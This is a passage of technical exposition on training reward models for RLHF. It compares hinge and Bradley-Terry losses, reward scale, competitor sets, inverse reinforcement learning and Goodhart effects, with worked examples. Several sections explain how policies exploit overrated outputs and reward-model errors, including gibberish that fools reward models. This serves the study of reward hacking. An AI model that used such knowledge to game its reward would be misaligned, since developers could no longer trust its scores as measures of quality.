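Splitting the judgements into pairs removes the maximum from the hinge loss but does not fully fix it. Suppose 45% of annotators pick A, 40% pick B and 15% pick C, and the developer turns each judgement into two pairs, with the chosen answer preferred to each of the others. The Bradley-Terry loss for each pair of outputs is lowest when the difference between their rewards equals the log of the ratio of their shares. One set of rewards produces all of these differences, and it is the same set that the full likelihood loss gives.

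No set of rewards can give every pair its best hinge difference. Taken separately, the pairwise losses are lowest when A leads B by 1, B leads C by 1 and A leads C by 1, but the first two leads put A ahead of C by 2. Rewards with those two leads have a total loss of 1.55 per judgement. The lowest possible total is 1.45, reached by giving A and B the same reward, 1 above C. The pairwise hinge therefore ties the two most popular answers. Tewari and Bartlett proved that this pairwise method is inconsistent when it uses the ordinary hinge but consistent when it uses the squared hinge.

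These failures all require disagreement. When some setting of the model ranks every example correctly, Zhong shows that losses on the strongest competitor, including the hinge, regain a guarantee. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency Versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, constructed data that a linear model could classify perfectly, and the expected error of the inconsistent hinge went to zero on these data. Zhong cites their experiments as cases where an inconsistent loss did significantly better than a consistent one. A consistent loss has its guarantee only when the model can represent any pattern of scores, which real models can't do. A hinge is a safer choice for problems with one clearly correct answer than for open-ended writing.

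### How the reward scale grows

When the model can rank every training pair correctly, the Bradley-Terry loss has no minimum. Once every pair is ranked correctly, scaling up the rewards always lowers the loss without changing the order of the outputs. Suppose the preferred output's reward is higher by 0.5, 1 and 2 in three pairs. Their losses add up to 0.914. Doubling every reward cuts the total to 0.458, and multiplying every reward by ten cuts it to 0.007.

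*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for graded preferences. Annotators rate how much better one response is than another on a scale from −3 to 3, and the model learns thresholds that divide reward differences into these grades. If every training example falls within the right thresholds, multiplying the rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. The thresholds kept growing when the researchers trained without a penalty on them, and penalizing their squared size solved this.

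Under the hinge, scaling up helps only until every pair meets the margin.

Mistakes on the training data limit the scale of Bradley-Terry rewards, because the loss on a wrongly ranked pair grows almost in proportion to the scale. If the model ranks 90% of its training pairs correctly and every pair has the same gap in reward, the loss is lowest when the gap is log 9, or about 2.2. If it ranks 99% correctly, the best gap is about 4.6. The scale therefore depends partly on how well the model fits its training set. A larger network, cleaner labels or a second pass through the data can increase the scale without changing which output ranks first.

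The scale also complicates comparisons between reward models. Afsharrad and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and one with learned thresholds on HelpSteer2, a set of graded human comparisons, and tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 pairs, scoring the worse response higher by 3.83 on average and by as much as 20. The model with thresholds misranked 282 pairs, by 0.50 on average and by at most 2.5.

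Large errors matter because if a reward model scored the worse of two outputs 20 higher than the better one, a policy at β = 1 would multiply the odds of the worse output by about 485 million. But a model with smaller rewards overall would also have smaller errors, and the penalty on thresholds limits the scale of only one model. The drop in the number of errors does not depend on scale. To know how much of the drop in their size is not just a difference in scale, we would need to divide each model's errors by the typical size of its reward differences.

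### Where the two losses converge

As the reward's scale grows, the Bradley-Terry loss can become more like the hinge loss. In a hypothetical example, a reward model computes an output's reward as w₁ times its politeness plus w₂ times its accuracy, and is trained on ten pairs. In nine pairs, the preferred output is one unit more polite and equally accurate. In the tenth, it is one unit more accurate and equally polite. Both weights start at zero and change at rates set by the total loss.

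| Training time | Hinge weights (politeness, accuracy) | Bradley-Terry weights (politeness, accuracy) | Bradley-Terry ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 2.07, 0.44 | 4.7 |
| 100 | 1, 1 | 6.80, 4.57 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1, 1 | 11.41, 9.21 | 1.2 |

Early in training, the Bradley-Terry loss increases the politeness weight faster because more pairs depend on it. Later, the nine politeness pairs have large leads and contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the accuracy weight catches up. The ratio of the weights approaches 1, which the hinge loss reached at the start.

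This changes how the model ranks outputs outside the training set. Suppose one new output is one unit more polite than another but two units less accurate. The hinge model scores the more accurate output higher. The Bradley-Terry model scores the more polite one higher at time 1 and the more accurate one higher at time 100.

For a large lead d, the Bradley-Terry loss is close to e^(−d), so a pair with a lead of 10 adds about 22,000 times as much to the loss as a pair with a lead of 20. For weights of a given large size, the loss is therefore lowest in the direction that makes the smallest lead as large as possible. This is the maximum-margin direction, and minimizing a hinge loss with a light penalty on the size of the weights leads to it too. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to this direction when the model is linear and can rank all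 its training data correctly. The two losses then order all outputs the same way, including outputs outside the training data.

Training may not reach this limit in practice. After 10,000 units of time, the Bradley-Terry weights in the example still differ by about a quarter. Reward models for language are not linear and usually get a single pass through noisy comparisons, so the number of pairs that support each feature still affects the result. But the limit does mean that, with clean data and long training, the loss alone may explain less of the difference between two reward models than the loss formulas suggest.

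### The reward scale and the policy

For example, suppose a reference policy produces five outputs equally often, with rewards of 2, 1, 1, −1 and −3. At β = 1, the optimised policy produces the best output 56% of the time. If the rewards double to 4, 2, 2, −2 and −6, which is equivalent to halving β, that share rises to 79%, and the KL divergence from the reference policy rises from 0.51 to 0.93. Doubling the rewards doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't change any measure of accuracy that depends only on ranking.

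Suppose a developer tunes β for one reward model and then trains that model for longer. If the rewards grow, the same β constrains the policy less, and the policy moves further towards whatever scores highest, whether or not the score is correct. Comparing two losses at a fixed β has the same problem, since one policy may exploit its reward model more only because the rewards are larger. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation on outputs from the reference policy removes most of this difference in scale.

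Dividing by a constant can't turn hinge rewards into Bradley-Terry rewards. In the two-output example, the reward differences for 55% and 90% agreement were 0.20 and 2.20 under the Bradley-Terry loss. Under the hinge loss both were 1, and dividing them by any constant would leave them equal.

Scale also matters when a developer adds the scores of two reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. LeCun and colleagues warn that separately trained models won't necessarily have matching energy scales. If one model fits its data better and produces larger rewards as a result, it will dominate the sum even when the developer meant to weight the two equally.

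### Flat rewards and slow learning

The optimal policy is only the destination, and the size of the reward differences also affects how fast training gets there. Consider a policy that assigns each output a number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logit of output y is

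π(y) × (r(y) − average reward under π).

If the policy's usual outputs all have nearly the same reward, these gradients are all close to zero. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance across the policy's outputs makes the whole RLHF objective flat, however accurate the reward model is. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy extremely slowly, and a less accurate one that produces more variance can get better results in the same time. The paper's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory.

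If a reward surface is flat because every reward is a hundred times too small, multiplying the rewards and β by a hundred restores the gradients without changing the optimal policy. A surface that is flat only where the policy produces its outputs is harder to fix. If one output scores 1 and all others score 0, a policy that produces the better output half the time has a gradient of 0.25 on that output's logit, while one that produces it 1% of the time has a gradient of about 0.01. This fits another result from Razin and colleagues, that the same reward model can work well for one language model and leave another with a flat objective.

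The strongest-competitor hinge can create this kind of flatness by itself. In the example where annotators split 40%, 30% and 30%, it gives all three answers the same reward, so a policy that produces only those answers has no reward gradient. The Bradley-Terry loss would keep a small gradient towards A. More variance is not always better, though, because a policy also learns faster when the variance comes from mistakes in the reward.

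### Combining preferences that conflict

The examples so far let the rewards take whatever values minimise the loss, but even then the result can contradict a majority of annotators. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs as the Borda count does. When every annotator compares every pair, this ranks outputs by their total number of wins.

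Suppose three annotators rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But B has seven wins to A's six, because all five annotators prefer B to C. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards put B about 0.30 above A, even though the majority prefers A. A pairwise hinge loss with a margin of 1 gives A and B equal rewards.

A reward model that cannot represent every set of rewards can violate Pareto optimality, which requires that if everyone prefers one output to another, it gets the higher reward. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen even when a linear reward model has the lowest possible loss. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle a developer cares about, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter. With principles as voters, a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward.

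They explain the cause using an example with one voter and three outputs. Each output is a point with two coordinates, and the reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates. The weight vector must have length 1, which limits how large the rewards can be. Here is their example with numbers filled in.

| Output | Coordinates | Voter's score, with weights (0.5, 1) | Learned reward, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
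| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The voter prefers c to b, but the learned reward ranks b above c. Outputs b and c are so close together that the loss on their comparison barely changes with the weights. Output a is much farther from both, and the losses on its comparisons with b and c fall as the first weight rises. Minimizing the total loss therefore puts almost all the weight on the first coordinate, which reverses the voter's order of b and c.

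This can happen without an explicit limit on the weights. When voters disagree about a pair, the loss contains one term for each order, so a very large reward difference in either direction produces a large loss. Enough disagreements therefore restrict the weights in much the same way as an explicit limit.

A more flexible reward model may not solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that violations can still occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with small neural networks that have one hidden layer and bounded weights. Their theorem for polynomials covers the Bradley-Terry loss and other smooth, strictly convex losses. It does not cover the hinge loss, which has straight sections, but in the example above, a hinge with a margin of 1 leads to nearly the same weights and the same reversal.

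These proofs show that training can reach the lowest possible loss and still reverse a unanimous preference. The developer would see no sign of this in the loss curve, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not help. However, the proofs depend on carefully placed outputs, and they do not show how often a large reward model makes such errors on real preference data.

Linear rewards might regain Pareto optimality if different comparisons went into the data. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that they do, under some further assumptions, when the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the outputs in each pair are equally far apart. Real datasets are far from meeting these conditions, since some kinds of difference between responses are much more common than others. Even with uniform coverage, the learned rewards can still go against a majority.

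## Choosing which competing outputs the loss sees

In practice, the hinge loss and the likelihood loss both use a competitor set, the competing outputs included in training. Neither loss constrains outputs outside this set. Developers cannot include every possible answer to a prompt, so they need to determine which answers they can safely leave out.

### When a missing output does no harm

LeCun and colleagues argue that the loss can safely ignore some wrong answers. A model that answers by searching for the highest-scoring output often has to use an approximate search, which may never reach some regions of the space of answers. Wrong answers in those regions may have high scores that training never lowers, because the search doesn't find them. But the model never gives those answers, so their scores don't matter. They count this as an advantage of losses that act only on the strongest competitor,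 since a likelihood loss puts effort into answers that the search will never find. They present the argument as an intuition and say that the theory for it did not yet exist.

The argument assumes that the same search finds competitors during training and picks the answer later. If the later search can reach outputs that the training search could not, some of them may have high rewards that training never corrected.

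The strongest competitor can change with every update. An output with a low reward early in training may have a high one at the end because it resembles outputs whose rewards have risen. Repeating the search after each update can account for these changes, but a fixed set of preference pairs can't, because annotators compared the outputs before the reward model existed.

In RLHF, the later search is usually the stronger one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained reward models for GPT-2 on human choices among four outputs. For two writing-style tasks, 5,000 choices were enough, so annotators saw 20,000 outputs. The policy then generated 2 million outputs, a hundred times as many, and each update moved it towards those with the highest rewards. For summaries, they collected up to 60,000 choices, and the policy still generated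 about eight times as many outputs as the annotators saw.

### A bad output that nobody compared

Suppose five known outputs for a prompt have rewards of 2, 1, 1, −1 and −3, and annotators prefer the first. A sixth output, F, is bad, but no annotator has compared it with another output, and the reward model happens to give it a reward of 5. The reference policy produces F 1% of the time and the other five equally often. The formula for the optimised policy, π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β), gives these results.

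| Output | Reward | Reference policy | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred output | 2 | 19.8% | 36% | 5% |
| Two middling outputs, together | 1 each | 39.6% | 26% | 1% |
| Two weak outputs, together | −1 and −3 | 39.6% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| F | 5 | 1% | 36% | 94% |

If F were in the competitor set, either loss would start correcting its reward at once. With a margin of 1, the hinge loss would be 1 − 2 + 5 = 4, and it would push down only F's reward. The likelihood loss would be about 3.09, and it would push F's reward down with a force of 0.918, because exp(5) makes up 92% of the sum of exponentials. If the rewards moved freely under the hinge loss, the preferred output's reward would rise to 4 and F's would fall to 3, where the loss reaches zero. F's probability under the policy at β = 1 would then drop from 36% to under 2%.

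Without F in the set, the hinge loss is already zero, because the preferred output leads the next best by exactly 1. The likelihood loss is 0.58, so training with it still widens the preferred output's lead over the other four, but the loss doesn't include F's reward. Training on the other outputs can still raise or lower F's reward indirectly. If F shares some feature with the preferred output, such as a confident tone, training may raise the rewards of both.

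A likelihood loss over every possible output would have included F, so the work that LeCun and colleagues call wasteful would have protected the developer against a stronger search later. A likelihood loss over only a handful of outputs lacks this protection, so switching to it from a hinge loss on the same handful would not ensure that F is corrected.

Part of the original argument still holds because of the KL penalty. If the reference policy produced F once in 10,000 outputs, F would make up 0.6% of the optimised policy's outputs at β = 1 and 14% at β = 0.5. At β = 1, F would need a reward of about 10 to make up more than half of them. A developer who keeps β high can therefore ignore very rare outputs unless their rewards are extremely high.

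F can also stand for a type of answer, such as one that ends with an invented quotation. If 1% of the reference policy's answers to every prompt were of this type, about 200 of 10,000 preference pairs would include one, and the reward model could learn from pairs on other prompts to score such answers lower. If only 0.01% were of this type, about two pairs would include one.

### Searching for the worst violation

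Structured support vector machines fill the competitor set by searching for the outputs that most need correcting. For each training example, the correct output must beat every competitor by a margin. Each of these requirements is a constraint, and there are far too many to list. Training therefore builds up a short list in rounds:

1. Fit the weights to the constraints collected so far.
2. For each example, search for the output with the highest total of reward and cost, where the cost is the margin that the correct output must have over it.
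3. If this output breaks its constraint by more than the current fit already allows for, add the constraint to the list.
4. Stop when the search finds nothing to add.

When an exact search stops, even outputs that never appeared on the list are guaranteed to violate the margin by no more than the allowance, because the worst violation is within it. An exact search would find F in the first round. Outputs that already satisfy the margin remain unconstrained and can end up in any order below it.

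This method requires one full search per training example in every round. *Cutting-Plane Training of Structural SVMs* (Joachims, Finley and Yu) develops a version of it and shows that, for a reformulated linear problem, the running time grows only in proportion to the number of examples. An exact search may still take too long to be practical for some kinds of output, such as the labels of all the regions in an image.

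Finley and Joachims's *Training Structural SVMs When Exact Inference Is Intractable* divides approximate searches into undergenerating and overgenerating ones. An undergenerating search, such as a greedy one that fixes one label at a time, covers only some of the valid outputs. An overgenerating search covers all of them and some invalid ones too, such as a region labelled half "road" and half "grass".

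An undergenerating search can underestimate the hinge loss because it may miss the highest-scoring output. In the example with F, a search that missed F would give a loss of 0 when the true loss is 4. An overgenerating search can overestimate the loss but not underestimate it, so if the loss is zero even with the invalid outputs included, every valid output satisfies its margin. Finley and Joachims compared the two approaches on models in which every pair of labels interacts, and found that the overgenerating methods had better theoretical properties and were more robust in experiments. Models trained with these methods also tended to choose whole labels rather than mixtures, even when the search allowed both.

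Sampling from a language model is an undergenerating search because it covers only some of the possible answers, so zero loss on the samples doesn't guarantee zero loss on the rest. An overgenerating search would need a valid upper bound on the reward over all possible texts. For a large neural network, any computable bound would probably be too loose to help.

### Rival plans and distributions over plans

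Robotics researchers faced the same choice in inverse reinforcement learning, which learns rewards from demonstrations. An expert drives a route or moves a robot's arm, and the method looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. The demonstration serves as the preferred output, but the data contain no rejected plans, so the method has to generate plans to compare it with.

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) uses a hinge-type loss to teach route planning to outdoor robots. An expert draws a route on a map divided into cells, each with features taken from satellite images or laser scans. The expert's route must outscore each competing route by a margin that grows with the number of cells the competitor visits that the expert did not. To find the strongest competitor at each training step, a planner raises the rewards of the cells the expert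 avoided and finds the best route on this altered map. The feature weights are then updated as in a structured support vector machine. If the expert's route scores highest even on the altered map, it beats every competitor on the original map by the required margin.

Each training step requires solving one planning problem per training map. Ratliff and colleagues used A*, a fast algorithm for finding the best route, both to find competitors and to plan the final routes. LeCun and colleagues' argument applies well here, because the search that plans the final routes is no stronger than the one used in training. A single demonstration changed the robot's behaviour in a new region. The planned routes kept to roads after a demonstration that followed a road, and stayed among trees after one that did so.

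If a type of terrain, such as water, never appears in the training maps, no competing route crosses it, and the demonstrations provide no evidence about its cost. Ratliff and colleagues let the developer add this information by hand, either by marking certain places as bad choices, which demands a larger margin over routes through them, or by requiring one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another.

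*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) replaced the single best rival with a distribution over routes and trained the reward with the likelihood loss. As in a conditional random field, each update requires averaging the features of all routes, weighted by each route's probability.

That average can be computed in two passes, without listing the routes. The backward pass starts at the destination and computes, for each junction, the sum of the exponentials for all routes from there. The ratios between these sums give the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts at the starting point and uses these probabilities to compute how often the model would use each road. Every training step requires both passes, and each pass covers the road network once for every road in the longest route considered.

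Ziebart and colleagues used this method to learn the preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Their algorithm could handle every route up to a fixed length, but they restricted the sum to a smaller class of reasonably good routes, which made training faster and limited the number of loops. Training therefore did not directly correct the model's scores for routes outside that class, such as long detours.

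This omission was probably safe because the reward depended on only 22 features, including miles of each road type and numbers of left and right turns. A detour uses the same kinds of roads and turns as the routes in the sum, so correcting the rewards for those routes also corrects the reward for the detour. LeCun and colleagues describe the general trade-off. A rigid model needs corrections on only a few outputs but may be unable to represent the right rewards, while a very flexible model needs corrections on many outputs. A reward model built on a large language model is much closer to the flexible end, so it is risky to assume that correcting a few outputs corrects the rest.

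On 7,403 test trips, the distribution over routes predicted drivers' routes better than maximum margin planning. Its most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance drivers travelled, compared with 75.3% for the margin method. It matched at least 90% of the distance on 53.0% of the trips, compared with 46.6%. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the margin method has trouble when no reward function makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative, which is common when people behave imperfectly. Disagreement among annotators causes similar trouble for the strongest-competitor hinge. The test measured only how well each model predicted drivers, so it didn't show how either would hold up against a policy that exploits errors in the rewards.

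Both projects also tried comparing single steps instead of whole plans. Ratliff and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the expert's next cell. It was typically right 70% to 85% of the time but produced poor routes. Ziebart and colleagues describe one flaw in such models. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A distribution over whole routes gives each a probability of one third. A model that chooses between roads at each junction gives 50% to the route that starts alone and 25% to each of the other two, because it compares each route only with the alternatives at that route's own junctions.

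### Estimating the sum from samples

When it isn't possible to compute the sum or find the strongest competitor exactly, the remaining option is to sample competitors. LeCun and colleagues treat the choice of loss and sampling method as one decision, since each determines which answers training will push down. Sampling competitors in proportion to exp(r(y)) and pushing each one down would, on average, reproduce the forces of the full likelihood loss. Such samples are hard to draw because doing so requires finding the outputs with high rewards.

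Contrastive divergence, which Hinton proposed, avoids a long search by starting at the correct answer. It makes a few random changes, guided by the model's current scores, and then lowers the score of the result. Each step takes little compute, and the correct answer tends to score higher than its close variants, but wrong answers far from it may keep their high scores. A developer who makes rejected answers by inserting an error into each preferred one gets similar coverage. The rejected answers include many near misses, but none like F unless F is also a near miss.

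Importance sampling estimates the whole sum from an arbitrary sampler q. It draws M outputs, weights each one to make up for how often q produces it, and takes the average:

Z ≈ (1 / M) Σ exp(r(y)) / q(y).

The estimate is right on average for any sampler that can produce every output, but it varies widely if the sampler is poor. In the example with F, the true sum is 161.7, of which F contributes 148.4. If q is the reference policy, a batch of 10 samples has a 90% chance of missing F, in which case the estimate is about 13. With 100 samples, the chance of missing F is still 37%. A sampler that drew outputs in proportion to exp(r(y)) would choose F 92% of the time.

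*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) gets closer to that ideal sampler by training a policy alongside the reward. A neural network computes the cost, or negative reward, of a robot's movements. In each round, the current policy produces new movements, which join a growing pool. The cost network trains on the demonstrations and the pool, and the policy then trains briefly against the updated cost. If the network wrongly gives a movement a low cost, the policy shifts towards producing it, so the movement enters the pool and the loss can correct its cost.

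The researchers found that when batches were small, the demonstrations had to go into the pool as well, because without them the loss often had no lower limit. The likelihood formula is −r(preferred) + log Z. If Z leaves out the preferred output, raising that output's reward keeps lowering the loss, with no increase in log Z to offset it.

Finn and colleagues compared their method with earlier fixed-sampler methods on simulated tasks, including steering around obstacles and inserting a peg into a hole. Giving the earlier methods more samples generally did not help, because the extra samples came from the same distribution. On a real robot, their method learned to place a dish in a rack on every attempt, while a fixed-sampler method never succeeded. For pouring almonds into a cup, the success rate was 84.7% with their method and 10% with the fixed-sampler method.

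However, the learned costs were reliable only near the movements in the pool. The 84.7% came from policies that trained on the new cup position while the cost was still being updated. When the researchers froze a learned cost and trained new policies against it, pouring succeeded only 34% of the time, though the reused cost for the dish task still worked every time. Finn and colleagues suggest that on the hardest tasks, a developer can keep the policy and discard the cost. This doesn't help a developer who wants to train several policies with one reward model, because another policy may try movements far from those in the pool.

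The method also takes more work than training on a fixed set, since every round needs new robot movements and more policy training. It doesn't need new human judgements, because it treats the demonstrations as better than whatever the policy produces. This assumption is less reliable for open-ended text, where a policy's answer may be as good as the preferred one.

### Choices, pairs and rankings for language models

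For language, human judgement is usually the scarce resource, so developers try to learn as much as possible from each prompt an annotator reads. Ziegler and colleagues used the likelihood loss with a sum over the four outputs the annotator saw. This sum doesn't need importance weights because the annotator chose from only these four, whereas the expert driver chose from all possible routes.

Showing annotators four outputs at once lets them evaluate more text for each prompt they read, but choosing among four is hard. On sentiment and on summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired annotators on only 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the summaries. A single choice also doesn't show how the other three outputs rank against each other.

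For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair in a ranking of outputs. They kept the pairs from one prompt together in a batch, so the network scored each output only once. When they mixed the pairs from all prompts, the reward model overfitted, because each output appeared in several separate updates.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) mentions the Plackett-Luce model as a more general alternative to Bradley-Terry when several ranked answers are available. The model treats the whole ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of all the outputs, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The loss is the sum of the negative log-likelihoods of these choices.

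Suppose an annotator sees four outputs from the earlier example and ranks them in the order A, B, D, F. Their current rewards are 2, 1, −1 and 5. The three losses produce these forces, where a positive number means the loss pushes that output's reward up.

| Output | Reward | Best of four only | All six pairs, added up | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
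| D | −1 | under 0.01 down | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| F | 5 | −0.93 | −2.93 | −2.91 |

Both ranking losses push F down about three times as hard as the single choice does, because F ranks below three outputs and the single choice records only that A beat it. They also raise B and D, which the single choice pushes down slightly even though both are better than F. Averaging the pairwise loss over its six pairs, instead of summing it, divides every force by six and leaves their proportions the same.

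None of this helps if F is not among the outputs shown. The pairs from a ranking of nine outputs cover only those nine. The next table gives the chance that F is among the outputs, first when they all come from the reference policy and then when they all come from the policy optimised at β = 1.

| Outputs shown | Pairs | Chance of including F, reference policy | Chance of including F, optimised policy |
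|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2% | 59% |
| 4 | 6 | 4% | 83% |
| 9 | 36 | 9% | 98% |

Showing the annotator more outputs from the reference policy slightly raises the chance of including F, but gives the annotator more work. Sampling from the optimised policy instead has a much larger effect, since a pair from that policy is over six times as likely to include F as a set of nine from the reference policy.

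### Taking competitors from the policy being trained

Ziegler and colleagues tested this change. In their offline runs, annotators compared only outputs from the reference policy. In their online runs, annotators also compared outputs from the policy being trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during training. To measure progress, they also collected some sets with two outputs from each policy and added these to the training data. These mixed sets are useful for correcting an output like F because annotators can compare it with ordinary answers, whereas two outputs from the policy being trained may share the same fault.

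Online collection made almost no difference for the style tasks, where annotators preferred the online model's text 50% of the time for sentiment and 52% for descriptiveness. It seemed to help with summaries. Annotators preferred the online model's summaries for 65% of news articles and for 71% or 64% of Reddit posts (the paper gives both figures). The offline model's summaries were also often inaccurate. The researchers caution that results varied a lot between training runs, and human labelling made repeated runs expensive, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

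Online collection was also difficult to run. A bug in labelling, reward training or policy training stopped all three, and the researchers often discovered a drop in label quality only after the reward model had trained on the bad labels. They recommended working in batches instead, keeping the reward model frozen while the policy trains and then collecting a new round of comparisons. Later methods that search for exploits and retrain on them are based on this approach.

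Even with online collection, the summarisers had a serious flaw. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Annotators still preferred their summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% for Reddit posts and 84% to 16% for news. The researchers suspect that some annotators checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. The copied summaries were in the competitor set, but the annotators kept choosing them, so the loss raised their rewards.

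## Why exploitation happens at the highest scores

An output can score near the top because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or both. A policy that searches for high scores therefore finds overrated outputs more often than random sampling would. Sometimes the only harm is that the chosen output is worse than its score suggests, but in other cases quality falls below that of the reference policy. The outcome depends on the kind of error, and the choice of loss affects some kinds much more than others.

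### Selection alone

Suppose an output's score is its true quality plus an independent error. Quality and error each follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-n then gives these averages.

| Outputs drawn | Winner's score | Part due to quality | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
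| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

The average error over all outputs is zero, but the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average error of 1.77. Quality and error contribute equally to its score, on average, because both have a standard deviation of 1. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 instead, the highest-scoring output would score 5.61 on average, and quality would contribute only 1.12 of that.

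This effect is called regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and "regressional" means that the winner's quality tends to be closer to the average than its score is.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same effect. The multiplier exp(r / β) is the product of one factor for quality and one for error, so at β = 0.5 the optimised policy gains 2 points of each.

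Quality keeps rising in both cases, so selection explains why top scores are inflated but not why quality collapses. A loss can reduce the inflation only by producing a more accurate reward model, because stretching or shrinking the scores doesn't change which response wins best-of-n.

### Average error can miss mistakes at the top

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the result of best-of-n as a weighted average. Let u be an output's rank among the reference policy's scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at that rank. The expected quality of the winner is

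∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

The weight n × u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. The highest-scoring of n draws comes from the top 0.1% of scores with probability 1 − 0.999^n, which is 1.6% for 16 draws and 63% for 1,000.

Gui and colleagues use this to bound how much a fault at the top can matter. If two reward models have the same curve Q except in the top fraction δ, the quality of their winners differs by at most (1 − (1 − δ)^n) times the range of possible quality. A small n therefore limits the harm from a fault that would matter at a large n.

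Random test pairs also rarely expose such a fault. If every output in the top 0.1% by reward model score were worthless, only about 0.2% of random pairs would include one, so this would lower the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But best-of-1,000 sampling would return a worthless output 63% of the time.

The cost of such mistakes is regret, the difference in true quality between the best policy and the one the developer gets. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, derive an upper bound on regret in which one term is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs, multiplied by

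√(average of π(y) / π_ref(y) over outputs y drawn from the new policy π).

If π produces only the top 0.1% of outputs, in their original proportions, the ratio is 1,000 and the multiplier is about 32. On a scale from 0 to 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.02 under the reference policy could become an average error of 0.63 under π. This worst case occurs only if all the error is in that top 0.1%. A policy that moved just as far from the reference policy, but towards outputs the model scores correctly, would not have this error.

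The hinge and Bradley-Terry losses weight pairs differently, but developers minimise the average of either one over the training data. A fault in a very small share of the data barely changes that average, so the fault can remain after training whichever loss they choose.

### Features that stop tracking quality

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the observed range fails outside it. Suppose an answer's true quality is 10L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words, and annotators compare only answers of 100 to 400 words. The longer answer is better in every pair, so a reward of w × L ranks all the training data correctly for any positive w. But quality peaks at 500 words and falls to zero by 1,000, while the reward keeps rising.

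If lengths under the reference policy follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, the optimal policy under the KL penalty has the same standard deviation, but its mean is 100 × w/β words higher.

| w/β | Average length (words) | Average reward (w = 1) | True quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 400 | 4 | 23 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 500 | 5 | 24 | 2 |
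| 4 | 700 | 7 | 20 | 8 |
| 6 | 900 | 9 | 8 | 18 |

Here quality does collapse, because the reward model's error grows along the same feature that the policy is increasing. Best-of-100 would be safer in this example. The responses it selects would average about 550 words, with a quality of 24.6.

Training with either loss on these comparisons would produce a positive w. The size of w could depend on the loss, but the developer can offset that by adjusting β. Correcting the direction requires comparisons that include very long answers and a reward model flexible enough to represent a peak.

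Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score text that readers recognise as gibberish above good reference answers.

### Errors on rare and common outputs

How soon quality falls depends on how often the reference policy produces the overrated outputs. Wahi (2026) demonstrates this in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculating every result exactly for five invented outputs and two proxy rewards.

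| Output | Probability under reference policy | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is nearly right about the three common outputs and overrates the two rare ones. Proxy B is nearly right about every output except a, which is the most common and is worthless. Best-of-n gives these averages.

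| Outputs drawn | Proxy A reward | True reward using A | True reward using B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.477 | 0.179 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 0.003 |
| 64 | 0.933 | 0.354 | under 0.001 |
| 256 | 0.978 | 0.183 | under 0.001 |

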